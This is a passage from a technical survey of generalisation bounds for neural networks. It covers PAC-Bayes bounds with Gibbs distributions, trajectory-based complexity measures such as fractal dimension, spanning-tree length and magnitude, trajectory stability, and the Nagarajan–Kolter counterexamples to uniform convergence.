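In *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024) give another way to compute the complexity term for a single model. They draw the model $h$ from a Gibbs distribution, which gives it a probability proportional to $e^{-\mu(h,S)}$ for a function $\mu$ that the user chooses. Comparing this distribution with the prior normally requires a constant that involves all possible models. Viallard and colleagues replace that constant using one extra model $h'$ drawn from the prior, which makes the confidence term slightly larger. With a uniform prior, the complexity term is $\mu(h',S)-\mu(h,S)$, which can be computed directly.

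For example, let $\mu$ be 6,000 times the training error on a ten-class problem with 60,000 examples. If $h'$ guesses at random and $h$ makes no training errors, $\mu(h') - \mu(h)$ is 5,400 and the bound on the gap is about 0.21. A smaller multiplier would lower the bound but make the distribution less likely to return a model that fits the data. The guarantee covers models drawn from the Gibbs distribution, and SGD and Adam don't sample from it.

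### What each method requires

Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, conclude that relative entropy and mutual information terms are essentially intractable for SGD and Adam on deep networks. For Adam, they consider replacing these terms with a stability assumption the only known way forward. The table compares the four fixes.

| Method | Cost of letting the set depend on the data | What somebody must assume or prove | Can we compute the cost for SGD or Adam? |
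|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiness (Herbrich and Williamson) | Logarithm of the number of models that equally lucky samples could produce | That the observed luckiness limits this number | For linear classifiers that SGD trains from zero, yes. For deep networks, we lack a suitable luckiness function. |
| Hypothesis set stability (Foster and colleagues) | The stability $\beta$, and the complexity of sets that move with the signs | That $\beta$ is of order $1/n$ for every pair of neighbouring samples | Not for deep networks. The exact complexity takes about $2^n$ training runs. |
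| Algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity (Sachs and colleagues) | Complexity of the models trained on all mixtures of two samples | No stability, but a bounded loss for the high-probability version | Not directly, because it takes $2^n$ training runs. We can bound it for SGD on smooth, strongly convex losses. |
| PAC-Bayes for random sets (Dupuis and colleagues) | Relative entropy between two distributions over sets | A bounded loss and a prior that covers the sets training can produce | Not for SGD or Adam. We can bound it for SGD with added Gaussian noise. |

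## Bounds over the whole training trajectory

Every training run produces a data-dependent set, the weight vectors it passes through. A run of 5,000 steps visits at most 5,000 networks, far fewer than the architecture can express. A bound on the largest generalisation gap in this set covers the final network and the network at any earlier step where we might have stopped.

Researchers usually leave out the start of the run. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, collect the weights from the step at which training gets close to a local minimum until the last step, and ignore their order. Call this set $W$. For losses between 0 and 1, the bounds in this field have a common form. With probability at least $1-\zeta$,

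$$\max_{w\in W}\big[L_{\mathcal D}(w)-\hat L_S(w)\big]\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{C(W)+I(S,W)+\ln(1/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C(W)$ measures the complexity of the trajectory, $I(S,W)$ measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the sample, and $\lesssim$ hides constants. Most research has focused on finding a good $C(W)$.

### Measuring the complexity of a trajectory

Suppose a network has two weights and the training run visits four points: $(0,0)$, $(0,0.1)$, $(10,0)$ and $(10,0.1)$. These form two pairs, with a distance of 0.1 between the points in each pair and 10 between the pairs.

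The simplest measure is the covering number $N_\delta$, the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to contain all the points. As in the covering argument of Sachs and colleagues, $C(W)$ is then about $\ln N_\delta$, and the bound gains a term proportional to $L\delta$, where $L$ is the most the loss can change when the weights move by one unit. In the example, covering the points takes four balls of radius 0.01, two of radius 0.1, or one of radius 11.

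Fractal dimension describes how quickly the covering number grows as the radius shrinks:

$$\dim W=\limsup_{\delta\to0}\frac{\ln N_\delta}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

A line segment has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2, even if they lie in a space with a million dimensions. Fractals can have dimensions in between.

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, began this line of work by approximating SGD with a random process in continuous time. The noise in the process has heavy tails, so it occasionally makes very large jumps. The simplest such process, pure noise with tail index $\alpha\le 2$, traces a path of dimension $\alpha$ in any space with at least two dimensions, and heavier tails mean a smaller $\alpha$. The number of parameters therefore need not appear in the bound. Under regularity conditions on the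 path, and for large enough $n$, they prove a two-sided bound of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{(\dim W+1)\,\ln^2(nL^2)+\ln(7M/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

The constant $M$ limits the dependence between the trajectory and the sample, and equals 1 if they are independent. With 50,000 examples, a dimension of 1.5, 95% confidence and $L=M=1$, the bound is about 0.15, and raising $L$ to 1,000 increases it to about 0.35. Nobody knows how large $n$ must be for the theorem to apply. Şimşekli and colleagues later corrected a mistake in the published version of the theorem.

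For deep networks $L$ can be enormous, because it can grow exponentially with depth. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, removed it by measuring the distance between two networks through their losses on the training examples:

$$\rho_S(w,w')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w',z_i)|.$$

Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function, so the distance between the two networks is zero. The bound then needs a more complicated measure of dependence on the data. With a simpler measure, the bound shrank more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$ until the 2024 PAC-Bayes theory for random sets by Dupuis and colleagues restored that rate.

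A real training run visits finitely many networks, and any finite set has dimension zero. In the four-point example, the dimension is zero because the covering number stays at 4 however small the radius gets. The theorems behind all these fractal bounds therefore describe an idealised process, although researchers estimate its dimension from real runs.

The usual estimate comes from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. In the example, it joins the points in each pair and then joins the two pairs, so its length is $0.1+0.1+10=10.2$. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, sample $k$ points from the run and see how the length grows with $k$. If it grows as $k^m$, they estimate the dimension as $1/(1-m)$. For points along a smooth curve, the length levels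 off, so $m=0$ and the dimension is 1. For points spread over a square, the length grows as $\sqrt k$, so $m=1/2$ and the dimension is 2. Birdal and colleagues call this the persistent homology dimension, after the method in topology that tracks how separate clusters merge as the scale increases.

Andreeva and colleagues avoid the dimension altogether and put the length $E$ of the tree into the bound. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, the largest gap along the run is at most

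$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1+4L\sqrt n\,E)}{n}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty(S,W)+\ln(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

This holds for every finite run and every sample size. If the distance between two networks is the share of training examples that exactly one of them gets wrong, then $L=1$. With 50,000 examples, the first term is 0.038 for a tree of length 10 and 0.047 for a tree of length 1,000. Counting 5,000 networks and ignoring the distances between them would give 0.037, so the tree improves on counting only if its total length is below about 5.6.

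Positive magnitude, their other measure, is roughly the number of points that we can tell apart at a scale $s$. Each point $a$ gets a weight $\beta(a)$, and the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_{b\in W}e^{-s\rho(a,b)}\beta(b)=1\quad\text{for every } a\in W.$$

The positive magnitude is the sum of the positive weights. Points that are close together share weight between them, so a tight cluster counts as little more than one point. The four points in the example have equal weights by symmetry, and their magnitude is $4/(1+e^{-0.1s}+e^{-10s}+e^{-10.0005s})$. It follows the covering number closely:

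| Ball radius | Covering number | Scale $s$ | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 2.10 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 100 | 4.00 |

In the bound, $2/s$ times the logarithm of the positive magnitude at scale $Ls$ replaces the tree term, and $s/n$ replaces $2/\sqrt n$. Choosing $s=\sqrt n$ gives the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

### Experiments on the generalisation gap

To test these measures, researchers train the same architecture many times with different learning rates and batch sizes, and check whether runs with more complex trajectories have larger generalisation gaps. The usual statistic is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of runs that the measure ranks in the same order as the gap, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. The granulated version compares only runs that differ in a single setting, and averages over the settings.

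Şimşekli and colleagues trained VGG convolutional networks with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The gap rose with the estimated dimension. The four-layer network had far fewer parameters than the others but a much higher dimension and a much larger gap. Birdal and colleagues found $\tau$ values of 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128. They also added the estimated dimension as a penalty to the training loss of a small convolutional network, which improved test accuracy, mostly at learning rates where ordinary training had performed poorly.

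Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli used a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes, and recorded 5,000 more steps after each run converged. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, $\tau$ was 0.68 with the ordinary distance between weights and 0.78 with the loss-based distance. The loss-based distance also did better for fully connected networks on MNIST and on California house prices.

Andreeva and colleagues repeated this design with larger architectures and the Adam optimiser. They tested three vision transformers (ViT, CaiT and Swin) and two graph neural networks (GraphSAGE and GatedGCN), which take each image as a graph of connected regions. The table gives the granulated coefficients computed with the loss-based distance for four combinations of model and data.

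| Model and data | Fractal dimension | Length of spanning tree | Positive magnitude ($s=\sqrt n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The low value for ViT combines two opposite results. The coefficient for the fractal dimension was 0.93 among runs that differed only in learning rate, but −0.67 among runs that differed only in batch size. The spanning tree and the magnitude gave positive coefficients for both settings on all four models in the table.

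### Objections to fractal dimension

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, repeated the 2023 grid and asked whether the learning rate explains the correlation. The learning rate directly affects the shape of the trajectory and also affects the generalisation gap, so the two could be correlated even if neither affects the other.

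The ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts, correlated more strongly with the gap on image data than the dimension did. For AlexNet, $\tau$ was −0.91 for the ratio and 0.69 for the dimension computed with ordinary distance. For the dimension computed with the loss-based distance, $\tau$ was −0.14, whereas the 2023 experiment had found 0.78. Some runs with high learning rates had small gaps but very high dimensions, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why the earlier experiment had no such runs. But on the house prices, the ratio predicted the gap poorly and the dimension did better.

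For each batch size separately, they then removed the part of the correlation that the learning rate could explain. For a five-layer network on MNIST with ordinary distance, a significant correlation remained at only one of six batch sizes. For a seven-layer network with the loss-based distance, it remained at all six. On the house prices, several of the remaining correlations were strongly negative, so a larger dimension went with a smaller gap.

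Tan and colleagues also ran two experiments that varied something other than the learning rate or batch size. In the first, they trained networks on random labels and then on the true labels, which produces networks that generalise poorly. For a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this gave larger gaps but lower dimensions than training from random weights. AlexNet showed the expected pattern, with a larger gap and a higher dimension. In the second, they varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, and neither version of the dimension followed the gap.

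These results do not contradict the theorems, because an upper bound can be true without rising and falling with the gap. Tan and colleagues suggest that the data-dependence term may be the larger one in some experiments. That could explain the results for networks pretrained on random labels, whose starting weights already contain information about the training images. But it would mean that the dimension alone cannot predict the gap.

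In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer network with 12,960 parameters on MNIST. The team included Şimşekli and Birdal, two originators of the dimension-based bounds, but neither version of the dimension captured the generalisation gap, and the length of the spanning tree correlated with it only weakly. They attribute this to large learning rates. When the curvature of the loss in some direction exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, gradient steps in that direction overshoot by more each time, and nearby runs move apart instead of settling together.

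Their replacement, the sharpness dimension, uses the matrix $I-\eta H$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. This matrix describes how one step stretches or shrinks small differences between two runs. We average the logarithms of its stretching factors over batches, then add the averages, largest first, stopping before the total becomes negative. If the averages are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two add up to 0.1 and the third would make the total negative, so the dimension is $2+0.1/0.4=2.25$. The sharpness dimension correlated best with the gap on the small network. In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, it gave the most consistent positive correlations across three optimisers, but on a five-layer network the older dimension did slightly better on the granulated coefficient.

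The new experiments do not settle the objection about learning rates. The grids again vary mainly the learning rate and batch size, and the learning rate appears in the formula for the sharpness dimension. The objection also applies to the spanning tree and the magnitude, since larger steps generally spread the visited points further apart.

### The data-dependence term

The term $I_\infty(S,W)$ in the bounds of Andreeva and colleagues is the total mutual information between the sample and the trajectory. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an event involving both can be more probable than it would be if the trajectory came from an independent sample. The term $\ln M$ plays the same role in the bound of Şimşekli and colleagues.

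With 50,000 training examples, the spanning-tree bound exceeds 1 once $I_\infty$ reaches about 11,000 nats, or 0.22 nats (about a third of a bit) per example. Computing $I_\infty$ would require the distribution of trajectories over all possible samples, and each trajectory has thousands of points in a space of millions of dimensions. Andreeva and colleagues know of no method for computing it.

The term can also be infinite. This happens when the data are continuous and no two samples can lead to the same trajectory, because the event that the sample could have produced the trajectory then has probability 1 when the trajectory was trained on that sample and 0 when the two are drawn independently. The experiments measured only the complexity of the trajectory, so their correlations are not evidence about this term.

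### Trajectory stability

Tuci and colleagues replace the information term with a stability assumption, which they call random set stability and Leroux and colleagues call trajectory stability. Suppose we train twice with the same random choices, on two samples that differ in $J$ examples. For any network we pick from the first run, the second run must contain one whose loss on any given example differs by at most $J\beta_n$, on average over the random choices. Unlike the hypothesis set stability of Foster and colleagues, this definition averages over the order of the examples. The resulting bound uses the complexity of the observed trajectory, so it does not require $2^n$ training runs.

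The proof divides the sample into $n/J$ blocks of $J$ examples. Pick the network with the largest gap on the trajectory. Its gap is the average of its gaps on the blocks, so we can treat one block at a time. Replace that block with fresh examples and train again. Stability provides a counterpart on the new trajectory whose test error and error on the old block each differ by at most $J\beta_n$. The new trajectory is independent of the old block, so the ordinary Rademacher argument applies to it with $J$ examples. On average over samples and random choices, the largest gap is therefore at most

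$$2\,\mathbb E\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}_{J}(W)\big]+2J\beta_n,$$

where $\hat{\mathfrak R}_J$ is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on $J$ fresh examples.

Increasing the block size $J$ reduces the first term but increases the second. Blocks of one example give a version of the ordinary stability bound. For a fixed hypothesis set $\beta_n=0$, so a single block of $n$ examples gives the ordinary Rademacher bound. For block sizes between these extremes, the first term is of order $1/\sqrt J$, and the best choice of $J$ is of order $\beta_n^{-2/3}$, which makes both terms of order $\beta_n^{1/3}$.

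If $\beta_n=1/n$, the bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data, instead of the four times needed at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. At 50,000 examples, $n^{-1/3}$ is about 0.027 and $n^{-1/2}$ is about 0.0045. With the constants included and a count of 5,000 networks as the measure of complexity, the best block size is about 2,200 and the bound is about 0.26. The same count gave 0.037 in the information-theoretic bound, but that figure leaves out the term that nobody can compute.

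Proving a stability of $1/n$ for a whole run is also difficult. Tuci and colleagues show that the stability of the set is at most the sum of the stabilities of the individual steps. For SGD on smooth convex losses, this gives a coefficient of order $T^2/n$ after $T$ steps. With 500 steps and 50,000 examples, $T^2/n$ is 5, which is too large to be useful.

They therefore estimated the coefficient by replacing 50 training examples, retraining, and comparing the losses of the two runs on 500 held-out examples. They did this while fine-tuning a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and GraphSAGE on MNIST for 500 steps. The table shows their results at a batch size of 64. At a batch size of 128, the estimated bounds were within one percentage point of those in the table.

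| Model | Learning rate | Estimated $\beta_n$ | Largest gap along the run | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | $10^{-4}$ | $4.7\times10^{-4}$ | 10.2% | 104% |
| ViT | $10^{-5}$ | $2.2\times10^{-4}$ | 7.2% | 68% |
| GraphSAGE | $10^{-4}$ | $2.6\times10^{-4}$ | 5.5% | 76% |
| GraphSAGE | $10^{-5}$ | $0.6\times10^{-4}$ | 4.6% | 48% |

Most of the estimates are below 100%, but they are roughly ten times the measured gap. They are also not guarantees, because $\beta_n$ is defined over every possible example, so testing 500 of them can only underestimate it, and because the theorem limits the average gap over samples, not the gap for one sample.

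Tuci and colleagues also prove versions of the bound that use the length of the spanning tree or positive magnitude, but these require a limit on how fast the loss changes with the weights, which takes a lot of computation to find. The estimated bounds in the table use the number of networks the run visited instead, so the shape of the trajectory affects them only through $\beta_n$.

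## The Nagarajan–Kolter counterexamples

A generalisation bound over a set of models needs an extra term if the set depends on the sample. Among fixed sets, which avoid this term, the best is the output set, which contains the models that training returns on typical samples. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed three tasks in which the trained model makes almost no errors on new data, but even the tightest two-sided bound over the output set, $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$, is close to 1.

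### A learner that fails on mirror images

An artificial learner shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian vectors centred on zero and a rule $h^*$ gives their correct labels. Given a sample $S$, the learner returns a model that gives the wrong label at $-x$ for every training input $x$ and follows $h^*$ everywhere else. There are only finitely many such points $-x$, so a new example lands on one with probability zero, and the training and test errors are both 0.

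Let $S'$ be the mirror image of $S$, with every input $x$ replaced by $-x$ and given its correct label. The model trained on $S$ gets every example in $S'$ wrong. The inputs $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, so $S'$ is just as typical a sample as $S$. A bound that holds for every pairing of a typical sample with a model trained on a typical sample must therefore cover this model on $S'$, where its error is 1 although its test error is 0. So $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ is 1, although the generalisation gap is 0.

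Nobody would use this learner. But Nagarajan and Kolter proved that gradient descent can behave in a similar way without anyone designing it to.

### A linear classifier with many noise coordinates

In their main example, each input has two parts. The first part, $x_1$, has a small number $K$ of signal coordinates and equals $2yu$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second part, $x_2$, has $D$ noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $32/D$ and do not depend on the label.

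The classifier predicts the sign of $h(x) = w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example to increase $y\,h(x)$. Each step adds $y$ times the input to the weights, so training ends with

$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The classifier is right when the score $y\,h(x)$ is positive. With $n = 1{,}000$ examples and $D = 1{,}000{,}000$ noise coordinates, a training example's score is the sum of three terms. The signal contributes $4n\|u\|^2 = 4$, as it does for every example. The example's own noise vector, which is part of $w_2$, contributes $\|x_2\|^2$, or about 32. The noise of the other training examples contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$, or about 1.

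| Example | Signal | Own noise | Noise of the other examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training sample | 4 | +32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

The training error is 0. A new example is misclassified only if the random contribution is below $-4$, which is about four standard deviations from its mean, so the test error is about 0.004%.

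The last row describes the flipped sample $S'$, which has the same signals and labels as $S$ but the opposite noise. All its scores are close to $-28$, so the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. Yet the noise is symmetric around zero, so $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$.

A norm bound gives no useful guarantee here. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, or about 190, and the inputs have length about 5.7. With $\gamma = 32$, a margin that nearly all the training examples reach, the middle term of the margin bound for linear classifiers is about 2.1. The term doesn't shrink with more data, because the weight vector's length grows as $\sqrt n$ and cancels the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator.

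A more precise description of the weights, such as one that fixes $w_1$ at $2nu$ and uses the fact that $w_2$ is Gaussian, would not help. The output set already takes all such information into account, and it can still fit any pattern of labels on the 1,000 training inputs. To fit a given pattern, we negate the noise of exactly those examples whose label should change, and then train on the result. The trained classifier gives the chosen labels on the original inputs, because each example's own noise contributes 32 and its signal only 4. Each of the $2^{1000}$ classifiers obtained this way still has a test error of about 0.004%.

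### The theorem and its proof

Nagarajan and Kolter's Theorem 3.1 states the result for any target error $\epsilon > 0$ and any $\delta$ below 1/4. If $D$ is at least a constant times both $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\epsilon)$, then

$$\epsilon_{\text{gen}} \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}} \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The constants in the proof are loose. For 1,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the proof requires about 13.5 million noise coordinates, although the calculation above shows that one million is enough.

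The obvious way to avoid the problem is to leave the bad samples out of the collection $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ of typical samples. This would be easy for any single classifier, because the probability that the classifier trained on $S$ gets 1,000 new examples all wrong is about $10^{-4{,}400}$.

But each classifier has a different bad sample, and we must discard the same collection of samples for all of them. Negating the noise in a sample $S$ gives a sample $S'$, and negating it again restores $S$, so each is the bad sample for the classifier trained on the other. To remove every bad combination, we would have to discard at least one sample from each such pair. The two samples in a pair are equally likely, so we would discard at least half of the total probability, while the definition allows only $\delta$.

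The formal proof uses a union bound. For a random sample $S$, four things can go wrong:

- $S$ is outside $\mathcal{S}_\delta$, with probability at most $\delta$.
- $S'$ is outside $\mathcal{S}_\delta$. This also has probability at most $\delta$, because $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$.
- The classifier trained on $S$ has a test error above $\epsilon$, with probability at most $\delta$.
- The classifier trained on $S$ gets at least one example in $S'$ right, with probability at most $2\delta/3$.

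These probabilities add up to at most $11\delta/3$, which is below 1 when $\delta$ is below 1/4, so for at least one sample none of the four events happens. The classifier trained on that sample belongs to the output set, has a test error of at most $\epsilon$ and misclassifies every point in a sample from $\mathcal{S}_\delta$. Its test error and its error on the misclassified sample therefore differ by at least $1-\epsilon$, so $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ is at least $1-\epsilon$.

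Locus Lab generalises the argument to a lemma for any algorithm with zero training error and a small test error. If we can transform almost every sample $S$ into a sample $S'$ that has the same distribution but that the model trained on $S$ gets completely wrong, then two-sided uniform convergence fails.

Theorem 3.1 also covers the ramp loss for margins $\gamma$ up to 1. For larger margins, Nagarajan and Kolter show that the full guarantee, the training term plus the uniform convergence term, can't be below 1/2 with the required confidence. They also treat PAC-Bayes bounds converted to apply to the trained model itself instead of a randomised predictor. The usual conversion adds terms for how much the loss changes when noise is added to the weights. In the linear example, such a bound is at least about 0.22, although the true gap is almost zero.

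### Bounds with a different value for each model

$\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ is a single value for the whole output set, whereas the norm bounds for neural networks give each model its own value. A per-model bound could be large for a few models and small for the rest. Theorem 3.1 alone doesn't rule this out, because it needs only one bad model.

In these examples, the tightest model-specific bound is nearly vacuous for most of the models that training returns. Nagarajan and Kolter define this bound as the largest difference between a model's test error and its error on any sample in $\mathcal{S}_\delta$. The union bound above shows that, for at least a fraction $1-11\delta/3$ of training samples, the trained model misclassifies every point of some sample in $\mathcal{S}_\delta$. The bound for each of these models is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this holds for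 more than 80% of training samples.

### Neural networks

The linear example needs many more noise coordinates than training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter's second provable example does not. It uses an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, random hidden weights that stay fixed, and one gradient step per example on the output weights. The trained network has an exact formula:

$$h(z) = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i \exp\left(\left\|\frac{z + x_i}{2}\right\|^2\right).$$

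Here the signal is $yu$ with $\|u\|^2 = D/4$, and the $D$ noise coordinates have variance 1. On a new example, each training example of the same class contributes about $e^{0.75D}$ and each example of the other class about $e^{0.5D}$, so the network classifies the new example correctly once $e^{0.25D}$ is much larger than $n$. To build the bad sample, we keep each training example's noise and negate its signal and its label. The original training example then contributes about $e^{D}$ in favour of the old label, which is now wrong, and each of the others contributes at most about $e^{0.75D}$. The network therefore misclassifies the bad sample under the same condition, so $D$ needs to grow only as $\ln n$. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = \epsilon = 0.05$, the proof's constants require about 17,000 noise coordinates.

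The third example is closer to ordinary practice, but it relies on an experiment because nobody has a formula for the trained network. In 1,000 dimensions, one class is uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and the other is uniform on a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They used SGD with a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate and stopping rule as in their MNIST experiments.

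The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. For the bad sample, Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. If the classes are equally common, this sample has the same distribution as the original, because the points are spread evenly over each sphere. The network misclassified every point in the bad sample, even with more than 60,000 points.

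Plots of the decision boundary show why the network still does well on new data. The boundary bulges past the outer sphere near training points on the inner sphere, and dips inside the inner sphere near training points on the outer one. It usually runs between the two spheres near a random test point. Each moved point is 0.1 from its original. In 1,000 dimensions, a new point is typically about 1.3 from the nearest of 65,000 training points, so it almost never falls in these distorted regions.

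### Simple boundaries with small-scale distortions

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that overparameterised deep networks generally behave this way. On a large scale, SGD finds a simple boundary, which is why the network generalises. On a small scale, the boundary has many fluctuations whose positions depend on the training sample. These fluctuations cover too little probability to affect the test error much, but they make uniform convergence fail.

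The conjecture builds on the result that, under some conditions, very wide networks behave like linear models with very many random features. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the weights of such a model split, as in the linear example, into a part that produces the simple boundary and a part made up of meaningless signals that gradient descent picked up from the training sample. They also suggest that the existing non-vacuous bounds for compressed or randomised networks may work because compression and randomisation suppress the second part.

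The evidence for this comes from the artificial tasks. The method used there is hard to apply to photographs, because it requires changing every training image in a way that keeps the distribution of images the same but makes the network fail on the changed images, and such a change may not exist.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found that what they call pseudo-overfitting can't fully explain why the norm bounds grew on MNIST. In pseudo-overfitting, a network has a simple boundary but much higher scores on its training points than on new points. This would make some margin bounds fail, because they also limit the difference between training and test margins. The linear classifier has this problem, with scores of about 36 on training examples and 4 on new ones, although the proof of Theorem 3.1 doesn't depend on it. On MNIST, the difference between the average training and test margins shrank as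 $n^{-0.33}$ and was much smaller than the margin of 10 used in the bounds.

### The output bias in the sphere example

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, argue that the sphere result comes from a particular combination of data and architecture. They study infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with squared error, which regression with the neural tangent kernel describes exactly. Only the last layer has a bias term, a constant added to the layer's output.

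Bachmann and colleagues prove that the output of such a network changes linearly along any straight line out from the origin. If $c$ is the output at the origin, then for any $\alpha > 0$

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,c.$$

Training with squared error makes the output exactly $+1$ at each training point on the inner sphere and $-1$ at each one on the outer sphere. Take a training point on the inner sphere and move it out to radius 1.1. The output there is $1.1 - 0.1c$, which is negative, and therefore correct, only if $c$ is above 11. If we move a training point from the outer sphere inwards, the output is $(0.1c-1)/1.1$, which is correct only if $c$ is above 10. The accuracy on the bad sample can therefore take only three values, apart from ties:

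| Output at the origin | Accuracy on the bad sample |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | 0 |
| Between 10 and 11 | The share of training points on the outer sphere |
| Above 11 | 1 |

The same formula shows how the network can be right on new points but wrong on the moved ones. Suppose $c = 5$, and let $v$ be the output at radius 1 in some direction. The output at radius 1.1 is then $1.1v - 0.5$, so the network is right on both spheres when $v$ is between 0 and about 0.45, as it can easily be in a new direction. But a training point on the inner sphere forces $v$ to be 1, and one on the outer sphere forces it to be about $-0.45$. Both values are outside the range, so the network is wrong on the opposite sphere in each case.

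The value of $c$ increases with the sample size. It approaches 21 for these radii in an approximation that uses the average kernel matrix and equal class sizes. The effect therefore disappears once the sample is large enough. At a fixed sample size, $c$ also increases with the size of the output bias, but only up to a limit that depends on the data. In experiments with 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.11, accuracy on the bad sample jumped at the sample sizes the theory predicted. A larger output bias removed the effect without extra data and improved test accuracy. Bachmann and colleagues saw the same jumps in a finite network with two hidden layers of width 1,000.

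Nagarajan and Kolter also tested splitting the network into a clean part and a noisy part. They decomposed the kernel predictor into its natural components and kept only the one that mattered most for the labels. It had perfect training and test accuracy but still failed on the bad sample when there was little data. Keeping the top ten components did no better. This doesn't rule out other ways of splitting a network, but it shows that a component can generalise perfectly and still fail on the bad sample.

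Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the sphere result doesn't point to a deeper problem with neural networks and doesn't carry over directly to other datasets. In the sphere task, only the length of the input determines the class, whereas ReLU networks with small biases respond mainly to its direction. In realistic data, the direction also carries information about the class. This weakens the spheres as evidence for the conjecture about deep networks. But the explanation does not apply to the linear classifier, for which uniform convergence fails because of the noise coordinates, and in the sphere task uniform convergence still fails at every sample size below the threshold.

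Nagarajan and Kolter had already reported that the effect depends on the settings. With an outer sphere of radius 2, SGD classified both the test data and the bad sample perfectly. Locus Lab adds that the effect may also disappear if training stops early or the sample grows, and that keeping it may require closer spheres, a larger network or longer training. In defence, it argues that $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ uses complete knowledge of the data distribution, while real bounds use little more than a limit on the size of the inputs. When the spheres are far apart, the boundary could still have small distortions that don't reach the other class, and a real bound might count them as complexity. Nagarajan and Kolter call their own version of this argument very informal.

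### What the counterexamples leave open

Later papers often describe the result too broadly. Leroux and colleagues write that every uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise random noise. That reasoning is closer to Zhang and colleagues' random-label argument about whole architectures. Theorem 3.1 concerns the output set, and the model that breaks the bound in its proof has a test error of at most $\epsilon$. The theorem also covers only one family of constructed tasks. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise cites Nagarajan and Kolter's paper as an argument that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning. Nagarajan's thesis describes the result more narrowly, as a failure in some example overparameterised settings.

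The theorem doesn't contradict the older result that a class of binary classifiers is learnable exactly when it has uniform convergence. Learnability requires an algorithm that does well on every distribution, while each counterexample concerns one algorithm on one distribution. In Feldman's convex problem, a sensible algorithm may never choose the minimiser of the training loss that generalises badly, but in the Nagarajan–Kolter counterexamples, training does return the models that make the bound fail.

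All three examples use models trained without explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work in other settings, such as gradient descent with weight decay. The proof also needs the absolute difference between training and test error, so it doesn't apply to one-sided bounds. In the linear example, dropping the noise weights leaves a classifier with only $K$ weights and a small generalisation bound, but no two-sided uniform convergence bound can extend that guarantee to the original classifier.

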